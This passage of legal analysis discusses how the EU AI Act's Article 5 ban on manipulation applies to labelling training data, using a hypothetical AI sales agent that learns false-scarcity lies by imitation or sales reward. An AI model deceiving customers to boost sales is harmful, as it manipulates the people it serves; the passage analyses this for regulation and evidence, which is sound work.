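Article 5 applies when someone markets, deploys or uses a system, so neither company breaks it just by labelling its training data, and nor does a researcher who puts a dataset online. The Act also exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. Its exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover practices that Article 5 bans or systems that fall under Article 50.

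Labels could still matter in an investigation. If the shop had labelled hundreds of replies "false scarcity" and trained its agent to imitate them, the training file would be strong evidence of purpose. If a competitor rewarded its agent for sales, the agent might learn to tell the same lies, and there would be no such file. The competitor could still be in breach if the ban covers unintended effects, but the regulator would have to build the case from conversations and stock records.

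This gives companies a reason not to label manipulative tactics at all, even though they need those labels to penalise the tactics in training. A company that labelled "false scarcity" to penalise it would have much the same data file as one that labelled it for imitation. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to check whether the training reward penalises the tactic or encourages it.
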